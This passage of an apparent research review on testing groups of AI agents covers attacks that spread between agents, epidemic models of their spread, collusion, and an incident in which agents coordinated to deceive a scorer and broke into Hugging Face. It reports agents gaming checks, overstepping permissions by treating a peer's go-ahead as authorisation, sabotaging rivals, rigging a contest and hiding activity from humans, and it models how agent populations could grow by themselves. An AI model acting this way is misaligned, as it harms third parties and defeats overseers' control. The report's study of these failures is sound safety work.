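After the two weeks, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and had Ash email a false accusation against a named person to all its contacts. Within minutes, other participants were asking about it. The harm resembles that of the forum attack at Microsoft, but this attack required only one agent with an address book. Another researcher told Ash and an agent named Flux to respond to each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Agents can also waste resources in this way when nobody is attacking them.

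Some attacks failed. An agent refused to publish a broadcast with hidden instructions for other agents, even when the researcher disguised them in code, in an image and as system commands. On the other chat server, an agent named Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and to an agent named Mira. Doug warned Mira, which had already complied, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy. Doug could see the pattern only because Mira had posted a summary of its own activity, which served as a very small common log.

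Agreement between agents can also be very little evidence that they are right. When a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira to say that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, both correctly refused to believe it, but both checked by asking the chat account that the impostor supposedly controlled. Because they relied on the same check, the second agent's agreement added no evidence.

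Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that vulnerabilities exist, for which one example is enough, and did not try to estimate failure rates. They did not document every failed attempt. For instance, several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before someone found a way.

### Missing comparisons

The Microsoft exercise also consists of case studies. Microsoft Research does not report how many times it tried each attack, what share of attempts succeeded or which models ran the six agents that passed on the worm. All six agents complied, but they belonged to one chain that began with one message, so they were not an independent random sample. Even if they had been, the result would be compatible at 95% confidence with a compliance rate as low as 61%, because $0.61^6$ is about 0.05.

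Whether a self-spreading message works can depend entirely on the model and also depends on the channel. Papadopoulos and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4.6 immune to their messages, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The messages they evolved failed to spread through posts on a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents were more distrustful and unrelated posts diluted the message. Only a hybrid that also used a malicious script had moderate success, on Gemini 3 Flash. They found several attempts on the real Moltbook but no sign that any had spread very successfully. Microsoft's worm travelled by direct message between agents on one company's internal platform, so it is weak evidence about what would happen on an open forum.

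The lack of controls is a bigger problem. Microsoft Research states that nobody could reproduce these patterns by testing agents in isolation, but it reports no comparison to support this. In the questionnaire attack, the researchers could have asked the victim directly. If it had told a stranger the same things, the intermediary would have hidden the attacker but would not have been needed for the leak. In the audit attack, they could have sent all three messages from one account. In the forum attack, they could have posted a true warning and a dull announcement and counted the comments on each. A thread of 299 comments may be less remarkable on a forum whose members are activated every few minutes. Some of the harm may be ordinary obedience that a test of one agent would have caught. The attacks would still be possible, but this would change what a developer ought to fix.

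A baseline can be easy to obtain. Huang and colleagues had two GPT-5 agents bargain over coffee beans 1,000 times without special tactics, and every outcome left both sides better off. They then gave the buyer strange tactics that a model had generated from Wikipedia articles, and some sellers accepted deals at a loss. Because no seller had taken a loss in the first 1,000 rounds, readers can attribute the later losses to the tactics. This market had only one buyer and one seller, but the same approach would work on a saved copy of a network.

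### Measuring how an attack spreads

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closer to a quantitative version. In its simulations, each person has an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants interact only by reading and writing documents that their users share. One document contains an instruction that assistants can store and copy into later documents. The researchers ran 36 scenarios, each with 3 to 12 assistants, twice for each of four models. Another model then judged whether each assistant's memory contained the attacker's goal.

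The attack's reach, the share of assistants that took on the goal, ranged from 38% with GPT-5.6 Luna to 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The study measured depth by the share of runs that reached each hop. The attack reached the fourth hop in 24% of runs with GPT-5.6 Luna and 76% of runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended or had no clean assistants left. The same difficulty occurs in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the trial closes, and the study borrows the usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimator. If $n_j$ runs reach hop $j$ and $d_j$ of them stop there with time and uninfected assistants to spare, the estimated share that reaches hop $h$ is:

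$$S_h = S_1\times\frac{n_1-d_1}{n_1}\times\frac{n_2-d_2}{n_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{n_{h-1}-d_{h-1}}{n_{h-1}}$$

The correction made a large difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had 65 of its 69 runs cut short. Its chains had an estimated 98% chance of continuing from one hop to the next. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Luna was 71%, which means that about half of its chains die out every two hops. Microsoft's worm was also cut short, by the caps on actions, so its hop count is a minimum.

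The study also measures exposure separately from resistance. A clean assistant that read an infected document adopted the goal 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of reads were of an infected document. Many assistants therefore stayed clean because they never read one. In larger simulations, which began with 30 assistants and three infected documents, the attack reached 60–100% of the assistants. Each assistant infected early on infected an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others (the reproduction number in epidemiology). However, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the 20% that infected the most caused 69% of transmissions. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Wiping an assistant's memory would not end such an outbreak, because the assistant could be reinfected by a document still in circulation.

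An attack can also fail to spread because the infected agent doesn't pass it on, not only because the target refuses it. In the paired meetings that Papadopoulos and colleagues arranged, agents with the infection in their standing instructions transmitted it 55% of the time. The carrier failed to spread it in 23% of meetings, sometimes by never mentioning it, and the target was responsible for the failure in 22%. A tester who counted every failure as resistance would overstate the targets' resistance by about a factor of two.

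The speed of detection and repair can matter as much as resistance. *AgentWorm* (2026) tested chains of up to five hops, ten for each condition, and projected the spread over a larger network with a standard model of disease. In each cycle, an infected agent contacts $k$ others, the attack succeeds with probability $\text{ASR}$, and people or software clean up a share $\gamma$ of the infected agents. Among $N$ agents, the number infected settles at:

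$$I^*=N\left(1-\frac{-\ln(1-\gamma)}{\ln(1+k\cdot\text{ASR})}\right)$$

*AgentWorm* treats $k\cdot\text{ASR}$ as the reproduction number and a value above 1 as the sign of a self-sustaining outbreak, but a much lower value is enough when repair is slow. For the mail agents described earlier, with ten colleagues each and one agent in twenty obeying, $k\cdot\text{ASR}$ is 0.5, so a message that each agent forwards only once would die out. But if infected agents try again every cycle and people clean up only 5% of them per cycle (the model's default), the infection settles at about 87% of the network. It would die out if people cleaned up more than a third per cycle. These projections assume that all agents have the same number of contacts, which is doubtful given the uneven spread in *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

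A repeat of the Microsoft exercise should record at least the following:

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of agents that carry out or take on the attack | Agents that never met the attack look resistant |
| Number of hops | Share of runs that reach each hop | Runs that end early make the attack look weaker |
| Reproduction number | New agents infected by each infected agent | An average hides the few agents or documents that cause most of the spread |
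| Time to detection | Time from the first message until a person or monitor notices, and then until clean-up | An attack that stops at a usage cap may look like one that somebody caught |
| Share resisting | Agents that refuse, out of those that received the attack | Agents that refuse everything score perfectly |

Testers should also report how hard they searched for an attack that worked. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, finding one for GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 development jobs. The researchers stopped their search on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, and warn that this is not evidence of immunity.

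### Microsoft's proposed defences

Microsoft Research proposes safeguards at several levels, but its report does not test them. Platforms should watch for unusual patterns in the network and keep records that let people trace a message across agents. They should also limit how many hops a message can travel and how fast agents can send, quarantine suspected outbreaks, and check whether accounts that vouch for one another are independent. An agent should require a stated reason before it acts and should not believe a claim merely because several peers repeat it. Developers should train models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted. People need a reliable way to step in, and controlled benchmarks should measure whether these safeguards work.

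The exercise gives some hints about defenses. The caps on actions stopped the worm, but only after every agent in the group had leaked private data. A limit of three hops would have stopped it sooner, although a platform that failed to connect a rewritten request with the original would restart the count. The limit would also have done little against the questionnaire, which needed only one intermediary. The reputation system, which was already in place as a safeguard, helped the false accusation spread. Checks that accounts are independent look more promising against the fictitious audit, since that attack relied on one person registering three accounts.

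Distrust between agents also has drawbacks. Shapira and colleagues saw Doug teach Mira how to download research papers, and an agent that rejected all advice from its peers would lose such help. When Doug and Mira dismissed the email about the hijacked accounts, they also rejected every other proof of identity that the sender offered. An owner who really had lost those accounts could not have recovered them that way. Any test of these defences should therefore include honest requests and count how many the agents refuse.

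## Observing groups of agents with no attacker present

In the Microsoft exercise, the harm began with a message a researcher wrote to cause it. Groups of agents can also do harm when nobody intends it. Each agent may competently carry out a reasonable instruction while the group jams a shared server, fixes prices or wrecks its members' work. Testers look for such failures by giving ordinary agents ordinary tasks in a shared setting and watching what they do.

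Observation alone rarely shows why a failure happened, so testers change one condition at a time, such as whether the agents can talk in private, and keep the model, the task and the other instructions the same. They run each version many times because the same agents may behave differently each time. They score the group as well as its members, basing the group's score on what happened in the setting because the agents' own reports may be wrong. Where they can, they also have one agent do the whole job alone for comparison.

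Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 15 scenarios in this way. In one, five agents worked in turn on a patient's treatment plan. The first added risk scores to the record, and the second recommended the plan that clinical guidelines supported. The third, told to act as a senior clinician with strong biases, recommended a worse plan. An auditor then checked for allergies and wrong doses, and a fifth agent wrote the final plan. In ten runs, the instructions to the last two agents did not mention the clinician's standing, and the final plan was right every time. In ten more, their instructions called the clinician highly experienced but warned that authorities can be wrong, and the final plan was wrong every time. If the description had no effect, all ten errors would fall in the second set by chance about once in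 185,000 tries.

Twenty runs were enough here because the effect was total. But the researchers did not test a single auditor alone, and one who read the same recommendation with the same description might have made the same mistake. The experiment is a good model of how to change one condition but weaker evidence that the failure depends on the group.

A comparison with agents working alone also has to account for how many tokens each method used and where it searched. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and found 266. Independent agents running the same model, Claude Mythos Preview, found 21. But the group used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the directories that Anthropic had assigned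 to the independent agents. Within those directories, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Each method also found flaws that the other missed, and they had only 12 in common.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals and whether they should cooperate. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to reach a settlement that would have left them better off. Collusion is cooperation between agents that should compete or work independently.

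| Failure | The agents' goals | What one agent's score may show | What the group's score may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Shared | The agent wrote working code | Nobody can combine the pieces |
| Conflict | Incompatible | The agent finished its user's task | It did so by locking out two others |
| Collusion | Shared with one another, but against somebody else's interests | The seller made a good profit | Buyers paid well above cost |

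Testers should decide which failure they are looking for before they choose a remedy. A private channel may help a team of programmers, but a regulator would not want competing sellers to have one.

### When every agent makes the same choice

Anthropic asked 30 agents, all running on the same model and starting at the same moment, to build a computer game together. Each could create a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with any name, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, more than half of the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar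 projects still ran into similar problems.

An agent's choice depends on its model, the software around it and what it has read so far. If these are the same for every agent, the agents will often make the same choice, even when they are free to pick from thousands of options. The ten employers who all reject the same applicant have this problem too.

Identical choices do more damage when agents share something scarce than when they pick the same branch name. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. An agent that makes requests more often than the rest gets its job through sooner, but when every agent does this, hardly any jobs get through.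 In Hammond's terms this is closer to conflict than to miscoordination, because each agent was trying to get its own jobs done first, though none was hostile.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and how cooperative the model is. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents could talk and still all betray one another at the same time. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and makers. The queue figures come from a single run.

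Agents that share a goal may also leave unrewarding work to one another. Huang, Jiang and colleagues gave three agents five rounds to divide the three steps of a project and told them that the project would fail if any step went unclaimed. When the steps offered moderately different rewards for the time they took, one run in six failed. When one or two steps offered very little for the time they took, five in six failed, because the agents kept waiting for one another to take them.

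### When the decisive fact stays private

In another experiment, Anthropic formed groups of four agents and had each group choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option. Each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and these facts together favoured the better option. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model, and in each episode the agents discussed the choice and then voted.

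Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could do the reasoning, but the groups failed to exchange information well. Most groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance because the shared facts favored the worse option and discussion gave those facts more weight. As in human groups, facts that everyone knows come up repeatedly, while an agent with a private fact may never mention it, or may drop it once the others seem to agree.

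Telling the agents to trust one another more would help a group use a fact that only one member knows, but it would also make the agents easier to fool. In a companion test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar in a contradiction. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed right about 85% of the time, while Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so it was probably better at judging when to trust, rather than simply more trusting or more suspicious.

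Huang, Jiang and colleagues report a similar failure, but their explanation fits their data badly. Seven agents searched popular outlets for a news story, three checked it against specialist sources, and an eleventh gave a verdict. The story was false, and the verdict was wrong in six of ten runs. The researchers suggest that the eleventh agent gave in to a mistaken majority. Yet in four of those six runs, more of the agents' judgements were "false" than "true", so following the majority would have produced the right verdict. The eleventh agent may have given popular sources too much weight, or it may have believed the story without being influenced by the group. Giving one agent all the evidence, as Anthropic did, would help distinguish these explanations.

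### How sellers collude without talking

Anthropic also put three to eight agents in charge of competing businesses in a Bertrand game, an economic model in which sellers offer the same product and the cheapest one gets the sale. All paid the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents read one another's prices on a public board and matched them to the penny.

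The sellers don't need to talk because they can all see the prices. Suppose that $n$ sellers share the market at price $p$, and each unit costs them $c$. Each earns $(p-c)/n$ per round. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny takes almost the whole $p-c$ once, but if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost, it earns nothing from then on. If the chance of another round is always $\delta$, keeping the high price is worth $(p-c)/\big(n(1-\delta)\big)$ in total, so it pays better than undercutting when:

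$$\delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}$$

For three sellers, $\delta$ must be at least 67%, and for eight, at least 87.5%. A seller that expects to meet the same rivals many more times therefore has good reason not to undercut them, even without communicating with them.

Matching prices do not prove collusion, however, because fierce competition also drives sellers to the same price, which in this game is the wholesale cost. The evidence of collusion is a price that stays well above cost, but Anthropic's account does not give the price at which the silent sellers matched.

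Huang, Jiang and colleagues gave three sellers a cost of 10 and counted a run as collusive if prices climbed over ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with plain instructions, in none of five when the researchers also advised the sellers to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they added a patient, long-term personality. They suggest that personality affects how often agents collude. It may, but if it had no effect, a gap as wide as none against three would still appear about one time in six. Reliably detecting a true difference between collusion rates of 20% and 60% would take roughly 25 runs of each version. The sellers could also broadcast short messages, so the runs don't show that agents will raise prices without communicating.

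### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic based its conflict test on something it had seen in real use. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program in a new language, but gave each copy a different language. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their code as someone else's. An agent whose work kept disappearing took this for sabotage and defended itself, and its defences looked like sabotage to the other two. Their instructions did not cover conflicts with another user's orders.

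Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: force, when one agent locked the others out; passivity, when all but one gave up; a truce that all three accepted; and conflicts that never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. In many of the successful runs, an agent worked out that the others probably had conflicting orders. The agents then apologised in notes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide.

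The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was. In some runs, an agent won by force and then gave the others their access back. In several others, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent whose language was Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and when it won, the losers abandoned their own users' instructions. The conflict ended peacefully, but none of the users had agreed to the outcome. A tester should therefore record how each conflict ended, the most harmful act in the run, and whether the agents consulted their users.

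### What better models repaired

The newer Claude models did better where the failure came from an agent misjudging the others. An agent that recognises its rival has its own orders can end a feud, and one that realises nobody else knows a fact has a reason to keep repeating it. But a model may also score better by cooperating less. In the game-building experiment, the older models merged a smaller share of their code as groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes.

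Using more capable models is less likely to fix a failure in which each agent already does what is best for itself. A seller that reasons better may find the profitable price sooner. Copies of a better model will also still behave alike, unless they consider what the others are about to do and deliberately do something else. This is an inference from how the failures work, because Anthropic does not compare models on collusion or identical choices.

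Training against one failure can also encourage another. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this field, describes an example in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. After Anthropic trained Claude to run businesses and resist hostile agents, the model lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. When Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

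Changing the rules of the setting may work when changing the model does not. Huang, Jiang and colleagues had three agents compete for cheap computing time and allowed an agent that finished a stage of its work to move another to the front of the queue. When this was free, two of the agents tended to do it for each other, use up the cheap hours and leave the third unable to finish. With a fee of $80, the alliance was brief and fewer runs ended with the third agent unable to finish.

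### Five simulated towns

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours or a few rounds, but the company Emergence AI ran simulated towns for 15 days. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five towns with ten agents each. The towns had the same roles, rules and starting resources and differed only in their models. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. Agents had to earn energy to survive. They could vote on laws, publish articles and declare friendships. They also had tools for punching, stealing and arson, all of which the rules prohibited.

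The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's own web account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the other figures come from the paper. In most of the confirmed deceptions, agents begged for credits and said they had none when the records showed they had some.

| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
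| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | 12 |

The results show the risk of relying on one measure. The GPT-5-mini town had the second-least crime, but its agents neglected to do what they needed to survive and all died within a week. The Claude town had no crime but the most confirmed deception. The researchers identified deceptions by having a model flag suspicious statements and then checking each flag against the town's records. In the mixed town, the records confirmed only 12 of 28 flags, partly because the model had marked truthful complaints about thefts and fires as lies.

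Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on which other agents it interacts with. Their best evidence is that Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions among themselves but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. The evidence that Claude agents picked up rule-breaking from other agents is much weaker. Emergence AI writes that these agents adopted "coercive tactics like intimidation and theft", but according to the paper, the two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent.

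The paper also suggests that crime in the mixed town may have levelled off because the agents developed some restraint. The web account gives a simpler explanation, that seven of the ten agents had died. The crime totals in the two accounts also differ, since the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, not 352.

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (September 2026) reported the researchers' view that the agents turned to crime because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. But the Grok town had 183 crimes in about four days, so crime did not require a long run. Emergence AI says that it makes no causal claims about the models. It ran each town several times and reports that the broad outcomes were consistent, but its figures come from only one run of each town. The company also used cheaper models, and the makers' best models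 might behave differently.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a group of agents did serious harm outside a simulation. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research later investigated on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had turned an internal service into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

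Most of the agents that found the board had tasks that appeared to be impossible, and they wanted to pass anyway. They could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them. They therefore worked together on ways to deceive it, and broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved their results.

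According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and access to the company's messaging platform. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. Its staff had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating.

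Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents coordinated others, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the rest useful information, which an agent working only for its own score would have had no reason to do. OpenAI adds that agents adopted one another's goals. One agent recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. When another agent posted a go-ahead, the first agent treated it as authorisation and continued.

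Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% joined in. Some refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

The 90% figure doesn't show how much the group influenced its members to cheat. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade. OpenAI's figures support this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. To measure the group's influence, testers would have to give agents the same tasks in a sealed network, some with no board, some with an empty board and some with a board on which other agents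 were already planning an attack. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because they could not run the main model, an internal research model.

The investigation had other limits. It lasted six working days on site and did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident. The investigators warn that this model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about and may have overstated how impressive their collaboration was.

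### Do staged settings provoke the behaviour?

Staged runs, like other red-team searches, cannot measure how often agents misbehave. Sceptics are right on this point when they object that researchers find misconduct because they set it up. Anthropic gave three agents orders that could not all be carried out, and Emergence AI gave its agents a tool for arson. People would also behave oddly in a town with no jobs, a constant threat of starvation and an easy way to burn down the library.

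The Hugging Face incident answers part of the objection. Nobody gave those agents a message board or a common goal, OpenAI had tried to keep them apart, and the company they attacked had nothing to do with the test. Anderson reports another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, saw copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 use public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

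But both cases occurred during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI's test conditions were harsh. The agents' job was to break into software, many had tasks they could not solve, and some had enough computing budget to keep trying for days. OpenAI had also left out protections that it uses in its products. It later found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of task by more than a factor of 100. The incident also provides no evidence about whether agents in a real market would fix prices, or whether a committee of agents would overlook a decisive fact.

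Testers can test this objection by varying the provocation. Anthropic could give its three agents the name of a person to ask when their work disappears. Emergence AI could remove the arson tool from one town and the threat of starvation from another. If the agents still fought in the milder versions, it would be hard to attribute the fighting to the staging. If they stopped, the developers would know which conditions to keep out of a real deployment.

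## Increasing the number of agents step by step

Most of the staged experiments described so far used fewer than 50 agents at a time, while companies already run thousands together. A developer who finds that ten agents can't do something dangerous will want to know whether the same is true of 10,000. Some results hold at any group size and others reverse, so testers have to measure the same thing at several sizes.

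### What larger groups get done

In Anthropic's game-building experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents each had 12 hours. Only the older models merged a much smaller share of their code as groups grew. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 submitted 876 contributions and Opus 4.6 submitted 980, and both left most of them unresolved. Neither assigning roles nor appointing one agent as chief executive made much difference. A test with only ten agents would have understated how badly the older models coordinate.

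Larger groups can also do better. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song et al., 2026) had groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents rebuild five large programs from scratch in six hours, without a leader or internet access. A single agent passed 19.3% of the tests on average, while eight agents passed 20.7%, 32 passed 26.5% and 128 passed 28.8%. An experiment that stopped at eight agents would have suggested that extra agents hardly help. On one of the programs, the document converter pandoc, the pass rate rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

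The agents also organised themselves differently depending on the size of the group. In the groups of 128, they chose reviewers by experience and reused a merging procedure that two of them had worked out. With 1,024 agents, several filled each specialised role, and others could take over when one failed. This redundancy is useful in a software team, but it would make a hostile group harder to stop.

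Other studies found that adding agents can hurt performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 set-ups with equal computing budgets. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis and up to 70% worse on planning tasks whose steps depend on one another. In *MECoBench* (2026), performance generally rose and then fell as teams grew from one agent to five. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li and Gu, 2026) attributes such losses to the effort of coordinating. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that groups did worse in all four settings tested when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents also stalled as teams grew.

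These results conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues held the total budget fixed, as did *MECoBench*, so each extra agent left less for the others. Zhan and colleagues gave every agent the full six hours. A firm deciding how to spend its computing budget needs a comparison with a fixed total. Zhan and colleagues' setup is closer to a group of agents that breaks into computers, since each new machine adds computing power.

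### How group size changes what agents agree on

The number of agents also affects how much the outcome depends on luck. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) studies a game in which agents repeatedly name the same object. At each step, a random speaker tells a random listener a word, and the listener remembers it. There is no right answer and no reward for agreeing, but the group drifts towards one word because an arbitrary early choice influences later ones. When GPT-4o agents chose between "dog" and "cat", the winning word varied from run to run in groups of eight, while groups of 800 settled on "cat" every time.

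Tanaka's model explains the difference. Each of $N$ agents has some probability of using each word, and a listener moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what it hears. If speakers send $m$ words at a time and have a slight tilt $h$ towards one of two words, the favoured word wins with a probability of about:

$$P \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-mNh/\alpha}}$$

When $m=1$, $\alpha=0.2$ and $h=0.01$, the favoured word wins about 60% of the time among eight agents, 99% among 100, and practically always among 800. In a large group, one listener's change of mind barely moves the average, so chance changes tend to cancel out while the bias keeps pushing every agent towards the same word. A bias too weak to notice in a small test can therefore decide the outcome in a large deployment.

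Large groups may also need longer tests. With no tilt, Tanaka's model predicts that the number of interactions before agreement grows with $N^2$, and experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 roughly matched this. Ten times as many agents would need 100 times as many interactions, or ten times as many per agent. However, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that larger groups agreed after about as many rounds as smaller ones, probably because its agents scored points for matching, while Tanaka's had no incentive to agree. Testers should run each group until its behaviour settles instead of stopping every group after the same number of turns.

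The group size at which chance stops affecting the outcome varies widely. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that the winning word became certain with as few as two agents for one model and pair of words, but only with about 10,000 for another. Group size could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". To simulate so many agents with little computation, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then drew choices from that record. This would not work for agents that write code, because they have too many possible histories.

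Some effects carry over from one group size to another. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents follow the majority in groups of 20 to 500, and found that this tendency was about the same or slightly stronger in larger groups. For this behaviour, a test with 50 agents would therefore have given a fair estimate of the result with 500.

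### Why collaboration could create a critical size

The groups in these experiments had a fixed number of members. *Ecology of AI Agents*, which Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka published in October 2026, examines what would happen if agents could add members themselves. They might steal the keys to a paid AI service, run a freely available model on hacked computers, copy their own model to an outside server, or recruit agents that are already running. In the paper's theory, an agent counts as a new member only if it can help add more, and a controller and its helper agents count as one member.

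Whether the population grows depends on additions and losses. Agents drop out when they run out of computing budget, lose their access, or get shut down. The theory uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $N$ | Number of agents in the population |
| $q$ | Chance that one agent's attempt to add members succeeds |
| $p(N)$ | Chance that a joint attempt by all $N$ agents succeeds |
| $\kappa$ | Average number of agents added per attempting agent after a success |
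| $\mu$ | Share of agents lost during the time one attempt takes |
| $N_{\text{ref}}$, $p_{\text{ref}}$ | A group size that testers have tried, and its success rate |
| $p_{\text{crit}}$ | Success rate at which additions equal losses |
| $\beta$ | Collaboration gain: how fast the chance of failure falls as the group grows |
| $N_{\text{crit}}$ | Group size at which additions equal losses |

If the agents work separately, they add $\kappa qN$ members on average during one interval and lose $\mu N$. The expected change is:

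$$\kappa qN-\mu N = N(\kappa q-\mu)$$

The number of agents multiplies both the gain and loss terms, so it does not affect which is larger. Suppose each agent makes one attempt per interval, one attempt in ten succeeds, each success adds one agent, and 20% of agents drop out per interval. Then 100 agents gain 10 and lose 20, while 10,000 agents gain 1,000 and lose 2,000. Both populations shrink by 10%. Agents that act separately therefore have no critical population size, and their population grows only if each agent is good enough for $q$ to exceed $\mu/\kappa$.

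If the agents collaborate on one attempt, $p(N)$ replaces $q$ and the expected change becomes $N(\kappa p(N)-\mu)$. The chance of success now depends on group size, so a small population can shrink while a large population of identical agents grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) also uses ecological models, to derive three indicators of AI risk.

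To calculate the critical size, Crawley and Tanaka need a formula for $p(N)$. They treat breaking into a system as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that each small increase in search depth $d$ resolves the same fraction of the cases that still fail, at a rate $\rho$:

$$1-p=(1-p_{\text{ref}})\,e^{-\rho(d-d_{\text{ref}})}$$

Searching one level deeper multiplies the number of paths by $B$ and takes about $B$ times as much work. If the group's useful work is proportional to its size, a group $N/N_{\text{ref}}$ times as large can therefore search $\ln(N/N_{\text{ref}})/\ln B$ levels deeper. Putting that depth into the formula and writing $\beta$ for $\rho/\ln B$ gives:

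$$1-p(N)=(1-p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}$$

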